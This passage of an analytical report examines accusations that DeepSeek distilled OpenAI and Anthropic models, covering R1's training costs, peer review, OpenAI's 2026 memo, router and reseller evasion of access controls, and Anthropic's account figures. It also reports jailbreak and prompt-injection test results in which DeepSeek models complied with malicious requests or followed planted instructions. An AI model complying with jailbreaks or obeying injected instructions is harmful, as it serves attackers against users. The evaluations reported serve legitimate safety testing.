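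The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) judged it likely that DeepSeek had distilled a strong chat model such as one of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. It cited cost, since without distillation a developer needs realistic prompts and human annotators to teach a model which answers people prefer. This argument relies on incentives rather than direct evidence. It concerns the training that makes a model a good assistant, which is much the same part where Lambert had expected to find OpenAI's outputs.

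OpenAI's models could have contributed to the last round of reinforcement learning without passing any of their wording to R1. DeepSeek trained two reward models to score R1's answers to general questions. For helpfulness, V3 compared each pair of answers four times, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs. For safety, DeepSeek used 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. It did not say who labelled the answers or which models wrote them.

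The account also leaves out DeepSeek's earlier reasoning models, including the internal one whose outputs it used in training V3. DeepSeek then used V3 to help write R1's cold-start data. Anything the internal model had learned from OpenAI's outputs could have reached R1 this way, even if no stage in the table above used those outputs directly.

### What the $294,000 paid for

DeepSeek's cost figure for R1 covers three items. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 hours of chip time, or $202,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. Creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 hours ($10,000), and training R1 took 41,000 hours ($82,000). DeepSeek ran 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and for about 80 hours to train R1.

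The total leaves out V3-Base, which cost about 19 times as much, as well as salaries and preliminary experiments on a model of about 30 billion parameters. DeepSeek counted only chip time, so the total wouldn't include payments for another company's API and can't be used to tell whether DeepSeek bought outputs from OpenAI.

A developer that can produce strong reasoning traces of its own for $202,000 has less need to copy o1's. But it first has to find a method that works, and DeepSeek's researchers describe two approaches that disappointed them. One used a model to score each step of the reasoning instead of the final answer. The other searched through possible continuations, as Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo searches through moves. These setbacks fit what OpenAI's Mark Chen had said in January, that DeepSeek independently found some of o1's core ideas. They are weaker evidence about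 whether DeepSeek trained on o1's traces, because the traces would not have shown how OpenAI trained the model.

### The exchange with Nature's referees

DeepSeek addressed the accusation most directly during peer review. Its researchers told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. They acknowledged that the base model, like most others, had taken in whatever AI-generated text was already on the web.

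Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face and one of the referees, said he could not be 100% sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples. But he thought other laboratories' replication attempts suggested that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication", though a publication can only report what a company says it did.

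Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, told Science News (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*) that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", which would let others verify and improve its algorithms. He also thought it premature to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the models. DeepSeek has been much less open about its data than about the method he praised it for sharing.

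*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* introduces a commentary in *Discover Artificial Intelligence* that faults the *Nature* study for being unclear about its training data and hard to reproduce. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek no points for explaining how it acquired its data. It gave credit for describing the source and purpose of synthetic data, but found that DeepSeek had not fully explained what data it acquired between V3 and R1, the part of the training where OpenAI's outputs would have been most useful.

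Peer review was unlikely to settle the dispute, because referees can assess a method and ask for more experiments or details, but they can't see which requests DeepSeek's employees sent to OpenAI in 2024. The denial still carries somewhat more weight than a press statement would, because DeepSeek made it under its researchers' names to experts who could have challenged it, and the company would be embarrassed if evidence later contradicted it.

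### Attempts to repeat the method

Tunstall based his opinion largely on replication. By September 2025 he thought it fairly clear that reinforcement learning alone was enough for very high performance, Scientific American reported. *DeepSeek-R1* cites follow-up work by several groups, including one at Tunstall's company. Sun said that R1 might have inspired, in some way, almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning in language models.

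If other laboratories can get good reasoning from DeepSeek's method, R1's abilities do not require secret access to o1's traces. This supports Chen's view of R1, but it does not show that DeepSeek took none of OpenAI's outputs. A company with a working method could still use a competitor's text to save time or improve its model's style.

Replications that start from a recent base model also have the same weakness as DeepSeek's own experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, because the base model's web training data may include ChatGPT text. To show that the recipe works without any help from OpenAI's models, someone would have to apply it to a large base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. That would be expensive, and few developers would have much use for the result.

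### How much of OpenAI's charge the reply answers

DeepSeek's denial to the referees covers only reasoning examples, while OpenAI's accusations to the House committee also cover grading and data preparation.

| OpenAI's claim in April 2025 | DeepSeek's account | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek employees extracted "reasoning outputs" | R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models | Only if DeepSeek trained R1 on what the employees extracted |
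| They used OpenAI's models to grade responses | Fixed rules, V3 and reward models graded responses during training | Only if the grading was for R1's training |
| They used OpenAI's models to filter and transform training data | V3 and human annotators rewrote the cold-start data | Probably, if the data was for R1 |
| R1's reasoning has similar structures and phrases | DeepSeek designed the style of R1's reasoning | Not necessarily, since DeepSeek could have designed a similar style |

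So both companies could be telling the truth about the first two rows, because DeepSeek's employees might have collected reasoning outputs and trained another model on them, or only studied them.

On grading, DeepSeek's own paper contains a partial explanation that neither company seems to have raised. The judge for AlpacaEval and a similar test, ArenaHard, was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. DeepSeek reported scores on both tests for R1-Zero, all three intermediate versions and R1, so its employees or someone working for them must have sent GPT-4 Turbo many requests to compare two answers. DeepSeek also used ArenaHard's prompt format when V3 picked the better answers for the helpfulness data. In OpenAI's records, routine testing would therefore look very much like the grading that produces training data.

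OpenAI could probably distinguish testing from collecting training data by the volume and content of the requests, because a test reuses a fixed set of questions, while DeepSeek's helpfulness data alone used 66,000 pairs. OpenAI has not published the numbers. Testing might also break OpenAI's terms if DeepSeek used the scores to decide how to develop R1, but that would be much less serious than what the committee described.

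DeepSeek could resolve some of this by publishing its fine-tuning data. It attached data to its submission for the referees, and the enlarged paper says the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data will be released "to the public at xxx", but the placeholder has not been replaced with a web address. With the real data, outsiders could search the cold-start set for the unusual characters that Rawat and colleagues found in o1's outputs. DeepSeek could remove incriminating examples before publishing, but V3-Base is public, so anyone with enough chips could fine-tune it on the released data. If the resulting model scored much lower than Dev3, that would suggest some data was missing.

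## The February 2026 memo to the House China committee

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the China committee a memo titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". In it, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. Ten months earlier, the public had seen only one paragraph of OpenAI's letter to the same committee. Reporters saw the memo itself, and they and later congressional witnesses quoted a good deal of it.

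The Decoder reported that, besides accusing DeepSeek, OpenAI used the memo to warn about China's new electricity capacity, which it put at ten times what the United States had added, and to mention that ChatGPT was growing by about 10% a month. So OpenAI was arguing for its own importance to the country as well as reporting misconduct.

### What OpenAI said about DeepSeek's employees

Seetharaman and Arámburo quote the two sentences on which the accusation mainly rests. In the first, OpenAI said it had "observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions, including reaching its models through "obfuscated third-party routers" and other means of hiding where requests came from. In the second, OpenAI said it knew that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models and obtain outputs for distillation".

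Access restrictions are rules about who may use the service, such as OpenAI's exclusion of China. In April 2025 OpenAI had accused DeepSeek's employees of getting around guardrails, which limit what a model will write for a customer who is already using it. Bloomberg's story, which Deccan Chronicle ran as *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, blurred this difference by saying that the employees had used routers to circumvent "guardrails". A router makes it harder to see who is using a model, but it doesn't make the model reveal more of its reasoning.

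The second sentence describes code that practically every API customer writes, which sends requests and stores the responses. The damaging words are "for distillation", because they state a purpose. OpenAI would have had to infer that purpose unless it had another source. OpenAI also referred to "U.S. AI models" in general, although it can't see what happens on a competitor's platform.

In the passages the press quoted, OpenAI did not explain how it connected the accounts to DeepSeek. If the employees were hiding behind routers, they may have revealed themselves by mistake, such as by using a company email address or sending the same prompts through a hidden account and an open one. They may also have used ChatGPT to help write the code, in which case OpenAI could have read about the scheme in its own records. This is a guess, but it would explain how OpenAI could "know" about code written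 on someone else's computer.

OpenAI's confidence also varied within the memo, or at least in accounts of it. OpenAI said it "knew" about the code, while Bloomberg reported that an internal review "suggests" DeepSeek employees tried to get around OpenAI's controls.

### How routers and resellers hide a customer

A router is a service that passes requests to several companies' models. Most customers use one for ordinary reasons. They can write their software once, switch to whichever model is cheapest, and keep working when one provider has an outage.

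CNAS divides a provider's evidence into four kinds: the prompts, the customer's identity, the network the request came from, and the customer's behaviour over time. A company that serves its own model directly sees nearly all of this. An intermediary such as a router can remove everything except the prompts, which the model needs in order to answer.

| Route to the model | What OpenAI can see | Who can identify the customer |
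|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own API | Prompts, account, payment, network address, pattern of use | OpenAI |
| Microsoft's cloud service | Possibly very little | Microsoft |
| A commercial router, such as OpenRouter | Prompts, but often the router's account and address | The router |
| Router software that the customer runs, such as LiteLLM | Prompts, with whatever account and address the customer has arranged | Possibly nobody else |
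| An unauthorised reseller | Prompts, mixed with those of other customers | The reseller, in some cases |

Routers also split the traffic. A developer can send a third of its requests to OpenAI directly, a third through Microsoft and a third through Amazon, and none of the three companies will see the full volume. Cloud companies promise their customers privacy, so they may not be free to share usage data with the model's owner.

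The memo also described networks of "unauthorized resellers of OpenAI's services". CNAS calls these businesses transfer stations. An operator obtains accounts in countries where OpenAI does business, installs free software that spreads requests across them, and sells access to people in China through servers often in Hong Kong or Singapore. When OpenAI closes one account, the software uses another. One such company, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among ordinary expenses like bandwidth.

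CloseAI claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients but, in CNAS's account, not DeepSeek. Bloomberg's story does not report that DeepSeek bought from any reseller, and presents the resellers as a separate problem that OpenAI had noticed. However, *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, says DeepSeek relied on resellers to develop better distillation methods.

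Using an intermediary is good evidence that someone wanted to evade OpenAI's controls, but it is poor evidence of their reason. OpenAI does not serve China, so a DeepSeek employee would also need a router or reseller to run a benchmark or get help with a spreadsheet. The router claim would be much stronger evidence of distillation if OpenAI had said how many requests came through and what they contained.

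It does strengthen OpenAI's case that DeepSeek's employees broke its rules on access. According to CNAS, using fraudulent credentials may also amount to wire fraud. In December 2024, Microsoft brought a civil case against the operators of a service that resold stolen credentials for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. The defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. That case concerned fake sexual images, not distillation, but it shows that an American company can sue a reseller if it has the evidence.

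### Multi-stage pipelines

OpenAI's accusation extended beyond DeepSeek. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, quoted the memo when he testified to the committee in April. In *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) said OpenAI had seen behaviour consistent with distillation from "several major Chinese LLM providers" and some university laboratories. According to a shortened version of Bloomberg's story in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI traced most distillation to China and some to Russia.

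"Consistent with" is a cautious phrase. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reported similar wording, that these groups used OpenAI's models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for making a competitor. Both phrases describe what the activity could achieve. The universities are an especially doubtful case. Helen Toner, who leads a research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, said in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that academics commonly distil commercial models. She added that most people regard this as legitimate if the researchers aren't building a commercial rival. OpenAI acknowledged in the memo that distillation has legitimate uses, and said it objected to "imitation frontier AI models".

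OpenAI also said that distillers had moved beyond extracting reasoning traces. Mahmood quotes the memo as describing "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", in which the teacher model helps at several points in the student's training. CNAS explains the parts. Suppose, for example, that a developer wants its model to get better at fixing software bugs.

The developer begins with synthetic data, which is training text that a model writes on request. The developer prompts the teacher model to invent thousands of small programs with realistic faults, describe each fault as a user might report it, and write the repair. Synthetic data is useful because good examples on the web are limited and companies keep many of the best ones private. It also lets the developer choose exactly which skills to train.

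Many of these examples will be bad, so the developer shows them to the teacher again, together with material from other sources, and asks it to reject duplicates, repairs that don't work and explanations with subtle mistakes. In this step the teacher only judges what the student should read and need not write any text for it. The developer then fine-tunes the student on what is left.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the student model writes its own repairs, and the teacher model grades them or picks the better of two. Mahmood describes this as simulating human feedback, because companies often pay people to make such comparisons.

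A student model that has learned from good examples can solve more of the problems in reinforcement learning, so it receives more useful rewards. CNAS argues that this lets a developer improve its model in larger steps than it could on its own.

OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek of much of this. In April 2025 it told the committee that DeepSeek's employees used OpenAI's models to grade responses and to filter and transform training data, which are the grading and cleaning stages. Mahmood presented these uses as a recent development, which they may have been for other companies. The memo's new allegations seem to have been that developers were generating synthetic data on a large scale and combining all these uses.

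Reuters and Bloomberg had both read the memo but defined distillation differently. In Reuters, Seetharaman and Arámburo defined it as having an established model evaluate a newer model's answers, which describes only the grading and would have given readers an odd impression of the method. Bloomberg defined it as training one model on another's output, which most people would take to mean copying text.

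### Compared with the claims of 2025

OpenAI was more definite than before about how DeepSeek's employees accessed its models, but only slightly more definite about how they used the outputs.

| Claim in the memo | Nearest claim in 2025 | New, repeated or firmer |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts linked to DeepSeek employees | April: DeepSeek employees used OpenAI's models | Repeated |
| Employees developed ways around access restrictions | April: the committee described aliases and dozens of accounts, without naming its source | Firmer, since OpenAI now said something similar itself |
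| Routers masked the source of requests | None | New |
| Employees wrote code to collect outputs for distillation | January: people took a large amount of data through the API. April: outputs "can be used" for distillation | Firmer about the purpose |
| Unauthorised resellers help customers evade controls | None | New, but not tied to DeepSeek |
| Other Chinese companies and university laboratories may be distilling | January: Chinese companies "constantly" try to distil American models | Firmer about companies, new about universities |
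| Distillers use multi-stage pipelines | April: DeepSeek used OpenAI's models to grade, filter and transform | Mostly repeated for DeepSeek |
| Copied models often lose their safeguards | None about distillation | New |

The fourth row shows the most important change, because in the memo, OpenAI said what DeepSeek's employees wanted the outputs for. In January 2025, according to Engadget, OpenAI and Microsoft were still trying to identify who was behind the accounts they had banned.

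OpenAI still gave no numbers. The quoted passages do not specify how many accounts the employees used, how many requests they sent, how much text they received or which OpenAI models produced it. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave counts of accounts and exchanges, so a company can evidently publish totals without revealing too much about its detection methods.

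The memo's lack of dates makes it unclear when the alleged conduct took place. "Ongoing efforts" implies that DeepSeek was still distilling in 2026, and FDD took the memo to mean that DeepSeek had continued to steal throughout the previous year. But the sentence about code is in the past tense, and the two sentences about employees give no dates. They could describe accounts that OpenAI closed in 2024, new ones from the month before the memo, or both. As with the April claims, dates would help determine whether OpenAI has a serious computer-misuse case.

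OpenAI also offered no public proof that any of its outputs entered a model that DeepSeek released. This is partly outside its control. CNAS notes that measuring the effect directly would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. An investigator would need DeepSeek's starting model, its private training data and the text it took from each American company, and the experiment could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models tend to do better on mathematics and programming than on more abstract puzzles, which could be because their developers copied the skills that are easiest to copy or because they concentrated on the skills that customers pay for.

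OpenAI could have used a variation on the method of Rawat and colleagues, which would have required fewer resources, to test whether a later DeepSeek model assigned higher probability to the responses sent to the suspect accounts than to similar responses that OpenAI had never sent to anyone. The press did not report any such test from the memo.

### R1 or its successor

Reporters disagreed about which model the accusation concerned. Bloomberg wrote that DeepSeek was extracting results "to train the next generation of its breakthrough R1 chatbot", a phrase that the Deccan Chronicle and the Taipei Times kept. That wording implies that the memo concerned a model DeepSeek had not yet released. Seetharaman and Arámburo said only that DeepSeek wanted to replicate American models and use them for its own training. Semafor's *US firms accused Chinese rivals of training their AIs using American models*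 (2026) mentioned R1 and said that DeepSeek had used distillation to improve its "models", so a reader could easily conclude that R1 was one of them.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the committee, said that Chinese companies would keep exploiting American models, "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". After discussing the memo, Mahmood turned to R1, which he described as the product of the first well-known "distillation attack".

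The two sentences about DeepSeek's employees do not name a DeepSeek model. Bloomberg's reading best fits the word "ongoing", since R1 had been finished for more than a year, but "next generation" is Bloomberg's phrase, not a quotation. If the memo concerns a successor to R1, it does not contradict DeepSeek's denial to *Nature*'s referees, which covered only R1, and it adds little to the case about R1 except as a sign of how DeepSeek's employees behave.

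### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI said that it had spent the previous year making its models harder to distil. Its best-known measure, introduced in April 2025, requires organisations that use its API to verify their identity before using some of its most advanced models. Someone has to present a government-issued document from a country that OpenAI serves, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. A person with dozens of accounts would therefore need dozens of other people's documents, but a reseller can pass a single check and then serve thousands of customers through that account.

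According to Semafor, the memo also said that OpenAI uses machine learning and human reviewers to find people who are scoring responses, trying to extract reasoning or generating large amounts of synthetic data. These warning signs of distillation correspond closely to the stages of the pipeline, and a router can't remove them because they depend on what the prompts ask for. Seetharaman and Arámburo reported that OpenAI removes users who appear to be distilling its models to build a rival.

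But honest customers do all of these things too. A company that runs a chatbot may score thousands of responses to check its quality, and a researcher may generate synthetic data for a small classifier, which OpenAI's business terms permit. Toner warned that many ways of curbing distillation would also flag legitimate activity and make the products harder to use.

Some invented figures show how quickly this becomes a problem. Suppose that 100 out of a million accounts are distilling, and that an automatic detector catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging just 0.5% of everyone else. It will flag

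$$90 + 0.005 \times 999{,}900 \approx 5{,}090$$

accounts, of which fewer than 2% are distilling. OpenAI can't simply ban everyone on that list, so it needs people to review the cases. The same arithmetic is a reason to be careful with phrases such as "consistent with distillation". An account can fit the pattern and still be innocent, and how often that happens depends on how much OpenAI checked before it wrote to Congress. For the DeepSeek accounts it had presumably checked a great deal, since it was prepared to name the company.

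According to OpenAI, these defences had not stopped distillation. It reported "new, obfuscated methods" of evading them, and CNAS quotes it as describing a "maturing ecosystem" that adapts to each new protection. This is plausible but hard to test, because a rise in detected distillation could mean either that there is more of it or that OpenAI's detectors have improved.

OpenAI's request to the government was fairly modest, at least in the part that Mahmood quotes. It wanted officials to work with industry "to establish norms and best practices on distillation defenses". Common rules would help with traffic split among several companies, because each company could look for the same signs, but they would do much less about a reseller in Hong Kong.

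OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, sounded less reliant on government help in July 2026. According to Semafor, he told reporters that public concern about distillation was reasonable, but that solving it was "ultimately" a technical question. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed the government for help, and Trump officials had threatened sanctions on Chinese companies. Brockman may have meant only that sanctions can't replace good detection. Still, if OpenAI can largely solve the problem itself, the case for sanctions is weaker.

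### Whether copied models lose their safeguards

OpenAI's main argument in the memo for treating distillation as a security problem, and not just a commercial one, was that safeguards are often lost when a developer copies a model's capabilities. OpenAI said this makes the copy easier to misuse in areas such as biology and chemistry. The Deep View quotes the memo's warning of "dangerous outputs in high-risk domains". FDD read the passage as a far more serious allegation, that DeepSeek may have tried to override ChatGPT's own protections on chemical and biological weapons. Bloomberg and The Deep View both describe a warning about copied models, so FDD probably misread it.

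A distilled model is likely to lack some of its teacher's safeguards. Some safeguards come from training, which teaches a model to refuse certain requests. Others are separate systems, such as filters that check prompts and staff who close suspicious accounts. A distiller doesn't receive the separate systems, and it could copy the refusals only by asking the teacher dangerous questions and keeping the answers. Someone who wants a better mathematics model has no reason to do that, and would normally discard any refusal as a failed example. The Frontier Model Forum was more cautious than OpenAI, saying that distillation may copy capabilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures".

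Tests of DeepSeek's models do show weak safeguards. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI, published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*. R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model CAISI tested, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a prompt to get past a model's refusals. The American models complied with 8%. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

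An independent test from January 2025 is more useful for judging OpenAI's explanation because it included a wider range of models. In *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models*, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran automated attacks on each model using 50 harmful prompts from a standard collection.

| Model | Harmful prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
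| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 86% |
| o1-preview | 26% |

R1 did worst, but the test had only 50 prompts, and Meta's largest Llama model failed on just two fewer. Nobody has suggested that Meta made that model by secretly distilling OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, one of the models DeepSeek might have copied, failed on 86% of the prompts. So a model can have weak safeguards without being a copy, and even a perfect copy of GPT-4o would have had weak ones. In its own tests, reported in the longer version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate and about equal to that of GPT-4o's May 2024 version.

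The comparison with o1-preview is more favourable to OpenAI's argument. If DeepSeek did learn from o1's reasoning, it acquired much of o1's ability but very little of its resistance to attack. But DeepSeek may have put less work into safety training than OpenAI did, which would explain this equally well.

OpenAI also complained in its memo that DeepSeek's chatbot censors answers about Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre. DeepSeek could hardly have copied this censorship from ChatGPT, so it must have added it through its own training or filters. DeepSeek can evidently make a model refuse when it wants to, which suggests that a distilled model's safeguards depend heavily on what its developer does after the copying.

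Publishing the weights creates a separate risk. Anyone who downloads R1 can run it without filters or account checks, and can fine-tune it until it stops refusing. This would be true even if DeepSeek had never used an OpenAI model. Distillation adds to the risk only by making the published model more capable, and nobody has measured how much it did that for DeepSeek. Most of these tests also measure whether a model will answer, not whether the answer would help someone make a weapon.

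A proper test of OpenAI's claim would compare the same model before and after distillation. DeepSeek's six small distilled models would suit this well because anyone can download them and the Qwen and Llama models they are based on. Their teacher was R1, so the experiment would provide evidence about distillation without anyone needing to know what DeepSeek took from OpenAI.

The argument became part of US policy anyway. According to ASIS International, a White House memo in April 2026 said that distillation lets foreign actors strip out security protocols. "Strip" suggests intent, whereas OpenAI had said that safeguards are often lost during distillation. Neither CAISI's results nor Cisco's show that DeepSeek deliberately removed any safeguards.

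### Timing and reception

Lunar New Year fell on 17 February 2026, five days after the memo. DeepSeek had released R1 shortly before the same holiday in 2025, and people were waiting to see whether it would do something similar. AIGazine reported that OpenAI told lawmakers it expected new models around the holiday. According to Bloomberg, DeepSeek had released only minor upgrades since R1 and was working on a model for agents that it had hoped to finish in late 2025.

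An accusation made just before a rival's release is convenient for the accuser. If the new model turned out to be excellent, American lawmakers would already have an explanation other than DeepSeek catching up by itself. OpenAI could correctly reply that a warning is most useful before the release. The timing is a reason to examine the evidence closely, but it doesn't show that the evidence is false.

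OpenAI also had money at stake. It charges for its best models, while DeepSeek gives its models away, and Bloomberg pointed out that this threatens American companies that have spent billions of dollars on data centres. The Deep View reported that DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models had been downloaded hundreds of millions of times and that Silicon Valley companies were already building products on them. FDD gave the example of Airbnb, which was using Chinese open models for customer support.

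The memo also arrived during a dispute over selling Nvidia chips to China. In late 2025 Trump had decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors there, which were about 18 months behind its best chips, and many members of Congress objected. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reported that Moolenaar told the commerce secretary on 28 January 2026, two weeks before the memo, that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used.

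Within two weeks, Moolenaar therefore had two explanations for DeepSeek's success: Nvidia's engineers and OpenAI's outputs. Both could be true, but the more of the success one explains, the less is left for the other to explain. Distillation also complicates the argument for export controls. FDD described it as a way around them, and CNAS notes that when an American model generates the training data, that computation runs on American chips. CNAS still concludes that the controls are worth having, because a developer needs its own chips to train on the extracted data and run the resulting model.

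Moolenaar's response to the memo went well beyond its evidence. "This is part of the CCP's playbook: steal, copy, and kill," he said in a statement the same day. The published quotations contain no claim that the Chinese Communist Party directed DeepSeek's employees. In late April, he and Garbarino, the chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security, opened an inquiry into Chinese models, naming DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax (*Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026).

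Some of the memo's readers made the case look better supported than it was. Mahmood told the committee that independent reporting had corroborated the claims about R1, citing January 2025 articles in the *Wall Street Journal* and *Fortune*. But the *Fortune* article, by Nolan, relayed what Sacks and OpenAI had said, so it was not independent corroboration. Mahmood also estimated that DeepSeek's researchers first used a few accounts to create a few thousand samples, citing DeepSeek's paper. But the few thousand examples in that paper are the cold-start set, which DeepSeek says it made mainly with R1-Zero.

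Toner was more careful, telling senators that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but that public information did not show how much this had helped them. She thought it unlikely to be the main reason they had stayed so close behind, and warned against basing policy on the assumption that Chinese progress comes only from theft. Her view deserves some weight because she served on OpenAI's board, though she left in 2023, before any of this happened.

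Others worried about where the campaign against distillation might lead. Willison pointed to an August 2026 open letter defending open-weight models and was surprised that it also supported distillation. The letter urged policymakers not to confuse a legitimate way of developing models with misappropriation.

DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately respond to Seetharaman and Arámburo's requests for comment. Bloomberg also received no immediate response from DeepSeek or the Chinese embassy in Washington. OpenAI declined to comment on the memo.

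## What Anthropic and the US government later reported about DeepSeek

Eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, also accused DeepSeek of distillation and, unlike OpenAI, published numbers. Anthropic can't see what happens on OpenAI's platform, so its report is separate evidence of how DeepSeek's staff behave, but not of what they took from OpenAI.

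### DeepSeek's accounts at Anthropic

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its response) with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the total.

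DeepSeek used its accounts to collect Claude's reasoning on many kinds of task, partly by having Claude write out the reasoning behind answers that were already complete. It also had Claude grade responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria, which let Claude serve as the scorer in reinforcement learning. In addition, Claude was asked to produce censorship-safe versions of questions that are politically sensitive in China, such as those about dissidents or party leaders.

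Anthropic's description of the reasoning and grading closely matches what OpenAI had told the House committee in April 2025. It also suggests what OpenAI might have meant by "reasoning outputs". A model's explanation of a finished answer need not follow the steps that led to it, but can still be good training material. If DeepSeek's employees asked OpenAI's models for such explanations, they could have collected many of them without seeing o1's hidden reasoning.

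The grading is as ambiguous as it was in OpenAI's case, but the political rewriting is harder to explain innocently. A team only comparing Claude with its own model would have little use for it, whereas a Chinese developer has to train its chatbot to steer away from such subjects. Anthropic again hedged, writing that this training was "likely" the purpose.

Anthropic explained its attribution better than OpenAI has. The accounts sent traffic in identical patterns at coordinated times and shared payment methods, which suggested a single operator. Anthropic used request metadata, the technical information that accompanies each prompt, to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It also cited network addresses and other signs of shared infrastructure for the three campaigns as a group, and claimed "high confidence" in its attributions. It published none of the underlying records,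 so outsiders can't check these claims.

Anthropic added that, in some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It did not name the partners or say whether DeepSeek was one of those cases. If OpenAI was one of the partners, the two companies may have helped each other identify DeepSeek's staff, which would make their accusations less independent than they appear.

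The count may be too high or too low. Anthropic described one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. If DeepSeek used a network like that, Anthropic had to decide which requests were DeepSeek's, and it did not explain how it did so.

A more serious gap is that Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's campaign and named no DeepSeek model that benefited. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the company was still training a model, and watched it through to the model's release. It reported no such timeline for DeepSeek, so the 150,000 exchanges could all have taken place after R1 came out.

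### How much 150,000 exchanges could teach

Anthropic did not say how long the responses were, so converting them to tokens requires assuming an average length. A natural comparison is DeepSeek's own dataset for distilling its small models, which has about 4.3 billion tokens.

| Assumed length of a response | Total for 150,000 exchanges | Share of DeepSeek's own set |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens (a short verdict) | 75 million | 2% |
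| 1,000 tokens | 150 million | 3% |
| 5,355 tokens (DeepSeek's own average) | 803 million | 19% |
| 15,000 tokens (very long reasoning) | 2.25 billion | 52% |

If half the exchanges were short verdicts and half were reasoning of the length DeepSeek normally used, they would total about 440 million tokens, a tenth of DeepSeek's set. To match that set, Claude would have had to write nearly 29,000 tokens per exchange.

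These are small amounts for a company that trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek generated more than five times as many reasoning and chat examples with its own models as it is known to have taken from Claude, and it would have discarded some of Claude's responses as wrong or repetitive. On this view, DeepSeek would have built much the same models without Claude's outputs.

A developer doesn't need much data if it uses the data at the right point in training. A few thousand cold-start examples were enough to raise V3-Base's AIME score steeply, and even a third of the exchanges, 50,000, would be many times that number.

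Token counts are also a poor measure of grading, because a verdict of a few words can determine whether thousands of tokens of the student model's own writing go into training. For R1's helpfulness scorer, DeepSeek had V3 compare 66,000 pairs of answers four times each, for a total of 264,000 comparisons. DeepSeek could have had Claude do more than half of that work with 150,000 exchanges. The finished scorer could then have scored any number of further answers without another request to Anthropic.

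Anthropic may also have missed some of DeepSeek's exchanges, since it could count only those it detected. Still, the reply shows only that 150,000 exchanges could have mattered. Whether they did depends on the stage of training in which DeepSeek used them, which nobody outside DeepSeek has stated. Anthropic nonetheless wrote that the three laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. That claim is much more plausible for MiniMax than for DeepSeek, because MiniMax had about 87 times as many exchanges.

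Anthropic had reasons to stress the threat. It competes with DeepSeek, and in the same report it argued that distillation strengthens the case for the export controls it has long supported. But it also competes with OpenAI and had no obvious interest in making OpenAI's accusation more credible. If Anthropic's attribution is right, DeepSeek's researchers were willing to use disguised accounts to collect an American model's reasoning and grades. That makes OpenAI's similar account more believable, though it still lacks numbers.

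### Google's report and the committee's second finding

Google published its own report on 12 February 2026, the day of OpenAI's memo, but it adds very little about DeepSeek. According to a later summary by the House Select Committee on the CCP, Google had seen a sharp rise in distillation attacks on its Gemini models, including one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at their reasoning. The attacks did not come only from China, and the committee did not connect DeepSeek with any of them. Google's figures confirm that somebody was trying to distil leading models on roughly the scale Anthropic described, but they don't corroborate Paech's suspicion that DeepSeek had trained R1-0528 on Gemini's outputs.

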